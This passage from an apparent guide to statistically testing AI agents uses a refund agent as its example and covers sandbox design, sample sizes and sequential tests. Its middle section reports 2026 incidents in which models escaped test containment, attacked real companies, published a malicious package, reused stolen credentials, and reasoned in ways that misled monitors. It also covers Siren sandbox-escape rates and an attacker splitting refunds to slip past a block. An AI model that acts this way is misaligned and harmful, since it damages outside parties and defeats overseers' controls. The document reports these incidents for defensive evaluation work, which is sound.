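Singh and colleagues distinguish agent-based sandboxes, which show how an agent uses its tools over many steps, from adversarial ones, which expose a system and its defenses to attack. Both are worth building. Suppose the shop's software blocks unapproved refunds above $200. An agent-based sandbox can measure how often the agent attempts such a refund in ordinary work, while an adversarial one can test whether a determined attacker can get around the block, for instance by splitting one large refund into several small ones. The attacker learns from each attempt and repeats whatever works, so mixing adversarial runs with ordinary cases would make the measured failure rate meaningless.

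Attacks also require stronger containment. Anthropic asks partners in its cybersecurity tests to have the model look for ways out of the sandbox before an evaluation starts. The model should do this without internet access, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.

Testing the agent and its safeguard separately can miss failures that involve both. Suppose the agent attempts a forbidden refund in 1 case in 500 and the safeguard stops 95% of the forbidden refunds in the tester's examples. The combined failure rate is 1 case in 10,000 only if the safeguard stops the agent's own mistakes equally often. If most of those mistakes are refunds of $190, it will stop almost none of them. Singh and colleagues accept that real test setups often combine several kinds of sandbox, but they warn that each new connection can become a way out of the sandbox. For the shop, a final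 round with the agent and its safeguards together is worth that risk, as long as the payment system is still a stand-in.

### When containment failed in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them. The models compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could measure their full abilities, and that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

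The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

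All four incidents happened in exercises, built by the same outside partner, in which a model had to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompts, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. No prompt listed which systems were off limits.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. This happened in four separate runs.
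- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems.
- An internal research model broke into a company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

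Anthropic first judged these cases to be closer to operational failures than model failures. It had changed its mind by September, partly because of experiments in which it restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and edited the evidence the model saw. Stronger signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the open connection, although it believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

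The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. Anthropic notes that the institute had given the model internet access on purpose. Checking for an accidental connection would therefore not have helped. When a test of an unreleased model needs internet access, Anthropic says it will check with the outside testers whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its permitted scope.

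Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely when nobody has asked a model to carry out a cyberattack, and a refund agent isn't asked to do that. A more likely accident for the shop is that a test agent with a live payment key issues a few hundred real refunds. Both accidents become possible when testers rely on one barrier and don't check it.

### What the laboratories changed

Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. It paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and resumed them with several layers of defense in place. A monitoring program now looks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

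Anthropic also asks testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as statements of fact, such as "You do not have internet access". If someone has left the connection open, the statement is false and may lead the model to treat real systems as simulated, while the instruction still applies. The shop could likewise write "Send refunds only to the test payment system" instead of telling the agent that no real money is involved.

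Monitors that read a model's reasoning can be misled by it. When Anthropic ran new monitors on the old transcripts, those that reviewed reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model had repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. The monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behavior. This is another reason to grade the refund agent by the payment records before reading its explanation.

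In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It now requires stronger isolation wherever software runs code written by a model, and designs its networks so that one compromised component can't open a path to the internet. Monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For likely breaches of a critical boundary, staff must pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes.

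A month later containment failed again. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment on September 20 and that the kill switch failed. OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The long-term aim is a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reports that in October the company ended internet access for frontier models during training.

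OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets rules for three stages: research in sandboxes, use by the company's staff, and public release. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) adds that a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that research jobs can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

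A fast stop is useful only if someone notices the problem. The refund agent handles about 28 cases an hour if it works around the clock. If the alert and the decision to act each took 30 minutes, the agent would finish about 28 more cases before anyone pressed the switch. The 35 seconds it then takes to stop would rarely add another. The shop would gain much more from an automatic limit on unusual payments than from a faster switch.

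Before each batch of tests, an engineer at the shop should try to reach an outside website and the real payment system from inside the sandbox, and start the tests only if both attempts fail. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents happened in January, but neither the company nor its partner noticed the open connection until July.

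## How many runs a failure-rate claim needs

Once the sandbox is sealed and the grader works, the shop has to decide how many cases to run, which depends mainly on the failure rate it wants to rule out. To show with 95% confidence that the rate of serious errors is below its limit of 1 in 1,000, the shop needs at least 2,995 runs with no serious errors.

### The zero-failure test

Suppose an agent makes a serious error with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. It completes n runs without a serious error with probability (1 − p)^n. An agent exactly at the shop's limit, p = 0.001, would complete 1,000 runs without a serious error 37% of the time, and 2,995 runs just under 5% of the time. A worse agent would do so less often. If the shop fixes the number of runs at 2,995 in advance and passes the agent only if no run fails, an unacceptable agent has at most a 1 in 20 chance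 of passing.

For other limits and confidence levels, let α be the chance of passing an agent that is exactly at the limit, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence. The test needs

(1 − p)^n ≤ α

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln α ÷ ln(1 − p)

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Failure-free runs needed at 95% confidence | Errors this rate allows in 20,000 cases |
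|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 2,000 |
| 5% | 59 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 200 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 20 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 2 |

Making the limit ten times stricter takes about ten times as many runs, so counting failures soon becomes impractical for limits far below 1 in 10,000. Raising the confidence level requires far fewer extra runs. At a limit of 1 in 1,000, the shop would need 2,302 runs for 90% confidence and 4,603 for 99%.

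When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so the formula simplifies to about n = 3/p. After n runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate (the highest rate still compatible with the results at 95% confidence) is therefore about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 runs without a failure, for example, the upper bound is about 1%. The approximation is good above about 30 runs, but with 10 runs it gives 30% when the exact figure is 26%.

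Medical researchers have long used the rule for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its discussion in the medical literature back to 1975 and notes that it also works for subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex, with the number of patients in the subgroup as the sample size. If 150 of the shop's 2,995 test cases came from customers writing in a second language, a test with no failures would give an upper bound of about 2% on the failure rate for those customers. The 3 in the rule applies only to 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a more general formula for small early trials, where a researcher may want a different level. The number is 2.3 for 90% confidence and 4.6 for 99%.

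The 95% is the chance that the test rejects an agent whose failure rate is exactly at the limit, not the chance that an agent that passed is acceptable. Suppose 100 candidate agents take the 2,995-run test. Ninety are exactly at the limit, and so barely acceptable at best, and the other 10 fail a tenth as often. On average, 4.5 of the 90 and 7.4 of the 10 would pass, so more than a third of the agents that passed would be no better than the limit.

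### What the formula assumes

The formula treats the runs as independent, but runs that share a task or a fault provide less information than the same number of independent runs. The model's provider can also cause this problem. Bhardwaj (2026) warns in *AgentAssay* that some providers store their answers to identical requests, which makes repeated runs look more consistent than they are.

The cases also have to come from the operational profile, and they should be new to the agent's developers. Rehan (2026) shows why in *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)*, which describes a method where one AI model writes tests from a product specification and another edits the agent's prompt until the agent passes them. Other tests stay hidden until the editing is finished. In one example, a customer-service agent's specification changed partway through. In the two attempts that succeeded, the revised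 agent passed every visible test but on average only 62.5% of the hidden ones. The hidden tests included more rewordings and borderline cases, so they may have been harder. Still, the shop shouldn't count any run that its engineers used to improve the prompt.

The agent must stay the same throughout the test. If run 1,700 reveals an error and an engineer fixes it, the earlier clean runs tested a different agent, and the count goes back to zero.

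Finally, the formula assumes that the grader catches every serious error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, similarly advises readers of trials that report no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If the refund agent's grader misses one error in ten, an agent at the limit will show only 0.9 errors per 1,000 runs, and the test needs 3,328 clean runs instead of 2,995. If the grader misses half, the test needs 5,990.

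False alarms have the opposite effect. If the grader wrongly flags 1 correct run in 200, as in the earlier example, even a perfect agent will almost never pass unless a person reviews the flagged runs. The reviewer needs the written definition of a serious error, because dismissing one real error would turn a failed test into a pass.

Even when all these assumptions hold, the bound applies to a single case, and a fraudster can open many. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 9.5%. The risk can grow faster if the fraudster can reuse what he gets from one conversation in the next, such as an order number that helps him pass the identity check.

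Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, work out how much this matters in tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task. In their example, the task has four steps, and the agent fails all ten of its attempts at each step. They ask how many attempts the agent could make in use before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The answer is up to 169 by a simple calculation if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. A shop worried about persistent fraudsters therefore needs to limit repeated attempts as well as test single cases.

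### When some runs fail

If a run fails, the tester can still calculate an upper bound, but it will be higher. The Clopper–Pearson method finds it by asking which failure rates would make so few failures surprising. Suppose k of n runs fail. The tester starts with a low assumed rate and raises it until the chance of seeing k failures or fewer drops to 5%. That rate is the upper bound. In symbols, it is the p for which

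Σ C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n − i) = α, summed from i = 0 to k

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n runs fail. With no failures, only the term (1 − p)^n remains, which is the zero-failure formula. With one failure in 2,995 runs, the upper bound is 1.58 in 1,000, so the shop can't make its claim.

The method guarantees that the upper bound falls below the true rate at most 5% of the time. Its drawback, according to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013), is that the intervals tend to be wide and to contain the true rate more often than required.

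The Wilson method is less cautious. It uses a bell curve to approximate the number of failures, with a width that depends on each rate under consideration. If p̂ is the share of runs that failed, the upper bound is

[p̂ + z²/2n + z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.645 for a 95% upper bound. With no failures this simplifies to z²/(n + z²), or about 2.7/(n + 2.7). By this method, 2,703 clean runs would be enough to support the shop's claim. But an agent exactly at the limit would get through 2,703 runs without an error 6.7% of the time, which is more than the 5% the shop agreed to.

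Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for small samples. They judge intervals by length as well as by how often they contain the true rate, which suits someone who wants a good estimate. The shop wants a limit on how often it will approve a bad agent, so Clopper–Pearson is the better choice.

Brown and colleagues warn against the interval in many introductory textbooks, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). With no failures, p̂ and the interval's width are both zero, so a single clean run would appear to prove that the agent never fails. Wiesbrock proposes a simplified version for large samples, p̂ ± z√(p̂/n), but it can mislead even with thousands of runs if few of them fail. After one failure in 2,995 runs, with the usual z of 1.96, it gives an upper limit of 0.99 failures per 1,000 runs. The shop would then pass the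 agent, although the Clopper–Pearson method does not support doing so.

Statistical software can cause a different error. Many programs report a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end, but the shop's claim is only about the upper end. After 2,995 clean runs, the upper end of a two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval is 1.23 in 1,000. An engineer who compared that number with the limit would wrongly conclude that the test had failed. Supporting the claim with a two-sided interval would take 3,688 clean runs.

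### The risk of rejecting a good agent

The calculations so far limit the shop's risk of approving a bad agent, but a zero-failure test is also very likely to reject a good one. An agent with a true error rate of 1 in 2,000, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 runs without an error. To have a 90% chance of passing, an agent would need a true rate of about 1 in 28,000.

The shop can reduce this risk by allowing a few failures, but it then needs more runs to keep 95% confidence. It has to set the number of allowed failures before the test starts.

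| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Chance of passing at 1 in 2,000 | Chance of passing at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | about 6,300 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | about 7,750 | 46% | 99% |
| 12 | about 19,440 | 82% | over 99% |

The best row depends on how good the agent probably is. If earlier work suggests about 1 error in 10,000 cases, allowing one failure is worthwhile because it cuts the chance of wrongly rejecting the agent from 26% to 8%, with 58% more runs. If the agent's error rate is only half the limit, a test it would reliably pass needs almost as many runs as the shop has cases in a month. Improving the agent first may then take less effort.

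Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run on a leading model costs $5–15. At that price, 2,995 runs would cost about $15,000–45,000, and 19,440 runs about $97,000–292,000. A refund run is probably much cheaper, but the shop should measure the cost of a few dozen runs before it chooses a row.

### Stopping when the results look good

Suppose the shop plans a zero-failure test and one of the 2,995 runs fails. An engineer suggests continuing to 4,740 runs, because one failure in that many would also support the claim. Each test on its own gives 95% confidence, but continuing after a failure gives the agent a second chance to pass. An agent exactly at the limit would pass the first test 5.0% of the time and the extended one a further 2.6%, for a total of 7.6%. If the shop were also willing to continue to 6,300 runs after a second failure, the total would be 9.4%.

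Each additional look at the results makes the test more likely to end on a lucky streak. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that a tester who chooses the number of runs or the pass mark after seeing results needs a separate calculation for the combined rule, because the original 95% figure no longer applies.

Retesting creates the same problem more slowly. Suppose an agent whose failure rate is at the limit fails a test, an engineer rewords its prompt without improving it, and the shop starts a new test of 2,995 runs. Over five attempts, the agent has a 23% chance of passing at least once. If the shop expects to need up to five attempts, it can keep the total risk at 5% by allowing each one only 1%, which requires 4,603 runs without a failure per attempt. It should also report the failed attempts alongside the successful one.

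A zero-failure test can safely stop at the first serious error, because the agent has already failed and stopping gives a bad agent no extra chance to pass. An agent whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would need about 950 runs on average to reach a verdict, so the full 2,995 runs are mostly needed to approve good agents.

### A sequential test for the refund agent

A sequential test's stopping rules let the tester check the results after every run. The best-known version is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which Bhardwaj adapts to AI agents. The tester chooses a bad rate and a good rate, then tracks which one the results fit better.

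For the refund agent, the bad rate is the limit of 1 in 1,000, and the shop might choose 1 in 10,000 as the good rate. After each run, the tester updates a ratio:

R = probability of the results at the bad rate ÷ probability of the results at the good rate

R starts at 1. A clean run multiplies it by 0.999/0.9999, or about 0.9991, because clean runs are slightly more likely from the good agent. A serious error multiplies it by 0.001/0.0001, or 10. The agent passes if R falls to 1/20 and fails if R rises to 10.

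These limits hold no matter when the test stops. If a series of results ends in a pass, R is 1/20 or less, so the bad agent is at most a twentieth as likely as the good agent to produce that series. This is true of every passing series, whatever its length, so the bad agent passes at most a twentieth as often as the good one, and therefore at most 5% of the time. The same argument with R at 10 shows that the good agent fails at most 10% of the time.

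If no run fails, the agent passes after 3,327 runs. That is 332 more than the zero-failure test requires, but one error doesn't necessarily end the test. Suppose the first 2,000 runs are clean and the next one contains a serious error. The clean runs lower R to 0.165, and the error raises it to 1.65. A second error by run 2,559 would push R above 10 and fail the agent. If there are no more errors, the agent passes at run 5,885.

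An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would pass this test about 96% of the time, after an average of about 4,100 runs. A fixed test that allows two failures gives such an agent almost the same chance but takes about 6,300 runs. An agent exactly at the limit would pass about 4.8% of the time, and the test would stop after an average of about 2,200 runs.

The savings have drawbacks. An agent whose failure rate is half the limit would pass only about 35% of the time, because the shop designed the test to recognize much better agents. The number of runs is also unpredictable, and a few tests will take very long. The shop can set a maximum beforehand, such as 10,000 runs, and treat an unfinished test as not passed. This doesn't make a bad agent more likely to pass, but it will reject a few more good ones.

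Bhardwaj uses Wald's standard approximation for the stopping points. In this example, it would pass the agent at 1/18 instead of 1/20, and an agent at the limit would then pass about 5.3% of the time. The difference is small, but the stricter 1/20 is easy to use and keeps that rate within the promised 5%.

### Checking published advice

For high-risk tests, such as those involving personal data or identity checks, Rehan recommends 50 runs of each test with no failures. By the zero-failure formula, that result rules out only failure rates above about 5.8%. An agent that failed 1 run in 100 would pass all 50 runs 61% of the time, and one at the shop's limit would do so 95% of the time. For ordinary tests, Rehan suggests 10 runs with at least 9 successes. One failure in 10 runs gives an upper bound of 39% on the failure rate.

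These numbers are useful for catching large faults during development. If a reworded prompt makes the agent skip the identity check in a fifth of its runs, 50 runs will almost certainly reveal it. But these numbers can't support a claim about rare errors. Rehan did not test the recommendation in the study. Testing one version of a specification already took 30–60 minutes, and the repeats would have multiplied that time.

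*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) is more careful with its statistics. It tests control programs that learned by trial and error to move simulated robots, not agents built on language models, but the arithmetic is the same. The paper calculates that showing a failure rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 runs if none fail, 77 if one fails and 105 if two fail. The formulas give the same numbers. At 95% confidence, the level in the refund agent's claim, it would take 59 runs with no failures.

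Their experiments used 10,000 runs for each combination of program and noise setting, far more than this minimum. They reset the simulator to a new random state before each run to keep the runs independent. They tested each program at nine settings for each type of noise, and made each of the nine tests stricter to keep the risk of wrongly approving any setting within the chosen limit. One program that controlled a simulated ant failed 0.76% of its runs without noise, with an upper bound of 0.98%, and passed. With the strongest deliberately harmful noise in the experiment, it failed 6.35% of its runs and did not pass.

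GS and colleagues suggest that testers save effort by starting with a few runs and adding more when the early results still leave room for a pass. Unless the tester adjusts the pass mark, stopping as soon as the results look good raises the risk of approving a program that fails too often. Someone who checks at 45, 77 and 105 runs and stops at the first pass has a 17.6% chance, rather than the intended 10%, of approving a program that fails exactly 5% of the time.

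Bhardwaj describes AgentAssay, software that doesn't force every result into a pass or a fail. It calculates a 95% interval for the agent's success rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the required rate, fails if the whole interval is below it, and otherwise gets the verdict "inconclusive". Under a similar rule with 95% confidence in each direction, the refund agent would pass if it made no errors in 2,995 runs, fail if it made seven or more, and get an inconclusive verdict if it made one to six.

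In Bhardwaj's example, an agent needs a success rate of 85% and succeeds in 45 of 50 runs. The Wilson formula gives an interval of 78.6% to 95.7%, while the interval in the paper is 78.9% to 95.8%. Both include 85%, so the verdict is inconclusive. With 180 successes in 200 runs, the lower end of the interval is 85.06% by the Wilson method, which is a pass, but 84.98% by Clopper–Pearson, which is inconclusive. AgentAssay uses Wilson intervals, but Bhardwaj's proof that the test limits wrong passes relies on Clopper–Pearson, so the proof doesn't cover this pass. The 85% requirement is also far looser than the refund agent's, since it allows 150 failures in 1,000 runs.

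Bhardwaj tested the software in 7,605 trials with five language models, covering online shopping, customer support and programming. The trials cost $227, about 3 cents each. Bhardwaj claims savings of 78–100% compared with a fixed test of 100 runs. The 78% comes from Wald's sequential test, which stopped after 22 runs. But every run in this comparison passed, so the sequential test stopped as early as it could. It would have needed more runs if the agent had failed a few times, and 22 runs without a failure leave an upper bound of about 13% on the failure rate.

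The 100% saving in model costs comes from analyzing recordings of earlier runs instead of making new ones. This can reveal previously unnoticed rule violations. But Bhardwaj acknowledges that old recordings can't show whether a new version of an agent is worse. If the shop changes its refund agent's model or prompt, it still has to pay for new runs.

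## Repeated tasks, correlated runs and comparing versions

A shop that runs each of its 40 test cases 25 times has tested the agent in only 40 situations. Even if none of the 1,000 runs fails, the shop can't rely on the 0.3% upper bound that the rule of three would give for the rate of serious errors. For example, if the agent mishandles gift cards and none of the 40 cases involves one, repeating the cases won't reveal the fault.

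Statisticians correct for this with the effective sample size, the number of independent runs that would carry as much information as the correlated runs actually made. The usual approximation is

n_eff = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per task, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between runs of the same task. If every task is equally likely to fail, ρ is 0. If each task always gives the same result, ρ is 1. For rare errors, ρ is roughly the chance that a case that went wrong once will go wrong again when the tester reruns it.

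With ρ = 0.5, the shop's 1,000 runs are equivalent to 1,000 ÷ 13, or about 77, independent runs. If none of them fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3.8%.

| ρ | Effective sample size | Upper bound after 1,000 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 294 | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 77 | 3.8% |
| 0.9 | 44 | 6.5% |
| 1 | 40 | 7.2% |

The bound in the last row holds for any ρ, as long as the shop drew the 40 tasks at random from its operational profile. Repeating a task can only lower the chance of a clean result, so an agent with a failure rate of 7.2% has at most a 5% chance of passing.

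The formula is exact for the uncertainty of an average, but only approximate when a test finds no failures. Suppose the agent never fails except on 7.2% of tasks, where it fails half the time. Running one of these weak tasks 25 times would almost certainly reveal a failure, but a random sample of 40 tasks has about a 5% chance of including none of them. The agent's overall failure rate is 3.6%, close to the formula's bound of 3.8%. If failure rates on the weak tasks varied widely, from almost 0% to almost 100%, the same ρ could give a bound of about 2%.

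Running each task only once avoids the problem, since with m = 1 the effective sample size equals n for any ρ. The shop should therefore draw 2,995 different cases from its records for its zero-failure test. The cases have to differ in more than names and amounts, because if an engineer generates 2,995 cases from 40 templates, each template is in effect a task with about 75 runs.

### Two levels of chance

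*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* shows where this formula comes from. In its model, each test result comes from two random steps. The tester first draws a task, on which the agent has a fixed probability of success. The agent then attempts the task and succeeds with that probability. The same reasoning applies one level up, when a tester averages over several fields of work, such as retail and banking.

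Two quantities describe the variation. The first, v, is the variance of the success probability from task to task. The second, q, measures luck within a task, and is the average of p(1 − p), where p is a task's success probability. With T tasks and m runs of each, the variance of the average success rate is

v/T + q/(Tm)

Extra repeats shrink only the second term, while extra tasks shrink both. Two runs of the same task have covariance v because they share its difficulty, and runs of different tasks have zero covariance. If all Tm runs were independent, the variance would be (v + q)/(Tm). The actual variance is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large, where ρ = v/(v + q) is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks.

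A tester can estimate the uncertainty without knowing v or q. If every task has the same number of runs, the tester calculates each task's success rate, takes the standard deviation of those rates, and divides by √T. The result is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth. To estimate v, the tester subtracts q/m from the variance of the observed rates, because luck makes tasks look more different than they are.

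The paper illustrates this with a simulation of 20 tasks, each given a random success probability between 0 and 1 and run 20 times. The average success rate was 48%. Treating the 400 runs as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, but the correct figure was 7.3 points, so the runs provided only about as much information as 47 independent ones. As the number of runs per task rose to 100, the standard error that assumed independence kept shrinking, but the correct one stayed large because there were still only 20 tasks.

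Raising a task's observed success rate to the power k overestimates measures of repeated success, such as pass^k. An agent that succeeds half the time has a 3.1% chance of five successes in a row, but this method gives 4.8% on average when the success rate is estimated from 20 runs.

### Finding a value for ρ

A test without failures can't be used to estimate ρ. Every task has a success rate of 100%, so the estimates of v and q are both zero, and the estimate of ρ is zero divided by zero. The shop has to get ρ from another source.

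Published tests give a rough idea of ρ. Bjarnason and colleagues had one coding agent attempt 500 tasks ten times each, and it succeeded 34.4% of the time. In five attempts at each task, it solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once and 15.5% every time, so some tasks were clearly much harder for it than others. The variation between the ten attempts gives a ρ of about 0.5. The same calculation for the other agents in the study gives values from below 0.1 to above 0.8, partly because ten attempts are too few to measure the variation well.

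On the business tasks that Li and colleagues created, the hierarchical framework's results for Qwen3.8-27B imply a ρ between about 0.3 and 0.7. Retail had the highest value of the five fields.

All these values describe ordinary failures, and ρ could be different for serious errors. An agent that misreads the refund policy will probably make the same mistake every time the case comes up, so ρ would be close to 1. An agent that pays twice only when two messages arrive in an unlucky order might rarely repeat the error.

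The shop can estimate ρ better from its own mistakes. Suppose ten cases went seriously wrong during development, and an engineer reruns each of them 20 times with the same version of the agent. If 100 of the 200 reruns go wrong again, ρ is about 0.5. The count must exclude the original ten failures, since the engineer chose the cases because of them. Ten cases give only a rough estimate, so the shop should also calculate its bound with a higher value of ρ.

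### New tasks or more repeats

The framework leaves the division of a testing budget to future work, but its variance formula already answers the question for an average success rate. If a new task costs no more than a repeat, the tester should never repeat a task. In practice, somebody has to write each task, check that it has a solution and prepare the answer key. When a new task costs c times as much as a run, the best number of runs per task is

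m = √(c × (1 − ρ) ÷ ρ)

Suppose a new task costs the shop $10, a run costs 10 cents, and ρ is 0.5. Then c is 100 and the best m is 10. A budget of $1,000 buys about 91 tasks with ten runs each, equivalent to about 165 independent runs. With one run per task, the shop could afford 99 tasks, equivalent to 99 independent runs. With 25 runs per task, it could afford 80 tasks, equivalent to about 154. The result isn't very sensitive to the number of repeats, so a rough value of ρ is good enough for planning.

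Repeats also show whether the agent gets a failed case wrong every time or was only unlucky, which a single run can't.

### Comparing two versions

Reusing tasks is an advantage when the shop changes its agent's model or prompt and wants to know whether the new version is better. If both versions attempt the same tasks, neither gets an easier set.

Comparisons still need many runs, because the same agent can score differently on the same tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They combined three models, two scaffolds and two temperatures into 12 configurations, and ran each one on the full benchmark ten times. The best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

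Developers often report improvements of 2 or 3 points after a single pass. If single-pass scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the scores of two identical agents would differ by at least 2 points about a third of the time.

The number of passes that each agent needs is

2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ ÷ Δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation between passes and Δ is the difference that the tester wants to detect. The 1.96 limits the risk of seeing a difference between equally good agents to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real one. At the median σ, detecting a gain of 2 points takes 9 passes per agent, and detecting 1 point takes 36. Because each pass contains 500 tasks, these are 4,500 and 18,000 runs of each agent. A tester who wants a 95% chance of noticing the 2-point gain needs 15 passes.

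Using the same tasks for both agents greatly reduces the number of runs needed. If each agent had attempted its own randomly chosen tasks, once each, detecting a rise from 34.4% to 36.4% would have taken about 9,000 runs per agent. But the 9-pass result applies only to those 500 tasks.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* illustrates both effects by comparing Qwen3.8-27B before and after extra training by trial and error. On 104 booking tasks, the success rate rose from 53.4% to 62.7%. Each rate has a standard error of more than 3 points. If the rates came from separate sets of tasks, the 9.3-point gain would have a standard error of 4.8 points and just miss the usual threshold for significance. Comparing the two versions on the same tasks reduces that standard error to 1.1 points, which leaves no real doubt that the model improved on this set.

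The 1.1-point error is about what random variation between runs of the same task would produce alone, so it doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. The model did better on 62 of the booking tasks and worse on 24. A different set might contain more of the kind that got worse, so the gain on new tasks is less certain than the small error suggests.

A shop should look closely at the tasks that got worse, since a better average doesn't help the customers whose cases now fail. Some of these declines will be due to chance. In the paper's task-by-task test, 35 of the 104 booking tasks got significantly better or worse, but about five would have appeared to do so even if nothing had changed.

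Rerunning only the cases that the old version failed is misleading. If the old version fails half the time on a group of difficult cases, an identical new version will pass about half of the cases that the old one failed. Both versions need fresh runs on the same cases, including those that the old one passed.

### Comparing small rates

Rare failures are much harder to compare. For two independent samples, the number of runs needed for each version is about

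(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. If a new version of the refund agent made serious errors in 1 case in 2,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the shop would need about 47,000 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of noticing. It is much cheaper to test the new version against the limit, which takes 2,995 clean runs, and give up on proving that it is better than the old one.

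Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reports that in Anthropic's November 2026 results, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios. The rate was 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. Distinguishing Mythos 5.2 from Opus 5.5 would take roughly 120,000 independent runs of each model, but about twenty of each are enough to distinguish Mythos 5.2 from Mythos 5.

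Anthropic's Siren evaluation tests this kind of behavior by giving models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes and leaving something useful outside (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*). It has more than 1,700 scenarios, according to 杨 (2026) in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*. In a test of that size, 3.1% is about 53 scenarios and 3.3% is about 56, so the two models would differ by three scenarios.

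The scenarios aren't independent either, because Anthropic built them on 26 flawed sandboxes, or about 65 scenarios per sandbox. If ρ between scenarios in the same sandbox were only 0.05, 1,700 of them would provide about as much information as 400 independent ones. Even if each sandbox counted as a single case, luck would be unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 3.1% and 39%.

The failure rate depends more on how failure is defined than on which of the two newer models is tested. Siren distinguishes between reaching outside the sandbox, using what is there, and using it without a reasonable basis for thinking it allowed. 杨 gives rates of 21–32% for reaching outside and 0.6–1.6% for unjustified use in the Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2. Comparing one model's rate of reaching outside with another's rate of unjustified use would therefore show a large difference even if the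 two models behaved equally well.

Some changes are large enough to detect with few runs. When Anthropic described the sandbox and its limits in the prompt, and told these newer models to stop and report if they lacked permission, they reached outside the sandbox in about 2% of scenarios or fewer. A drop from 21% to 2% could be confirmed with fewer than 50 independent runs of each version.

### Choosing tasks to save runs

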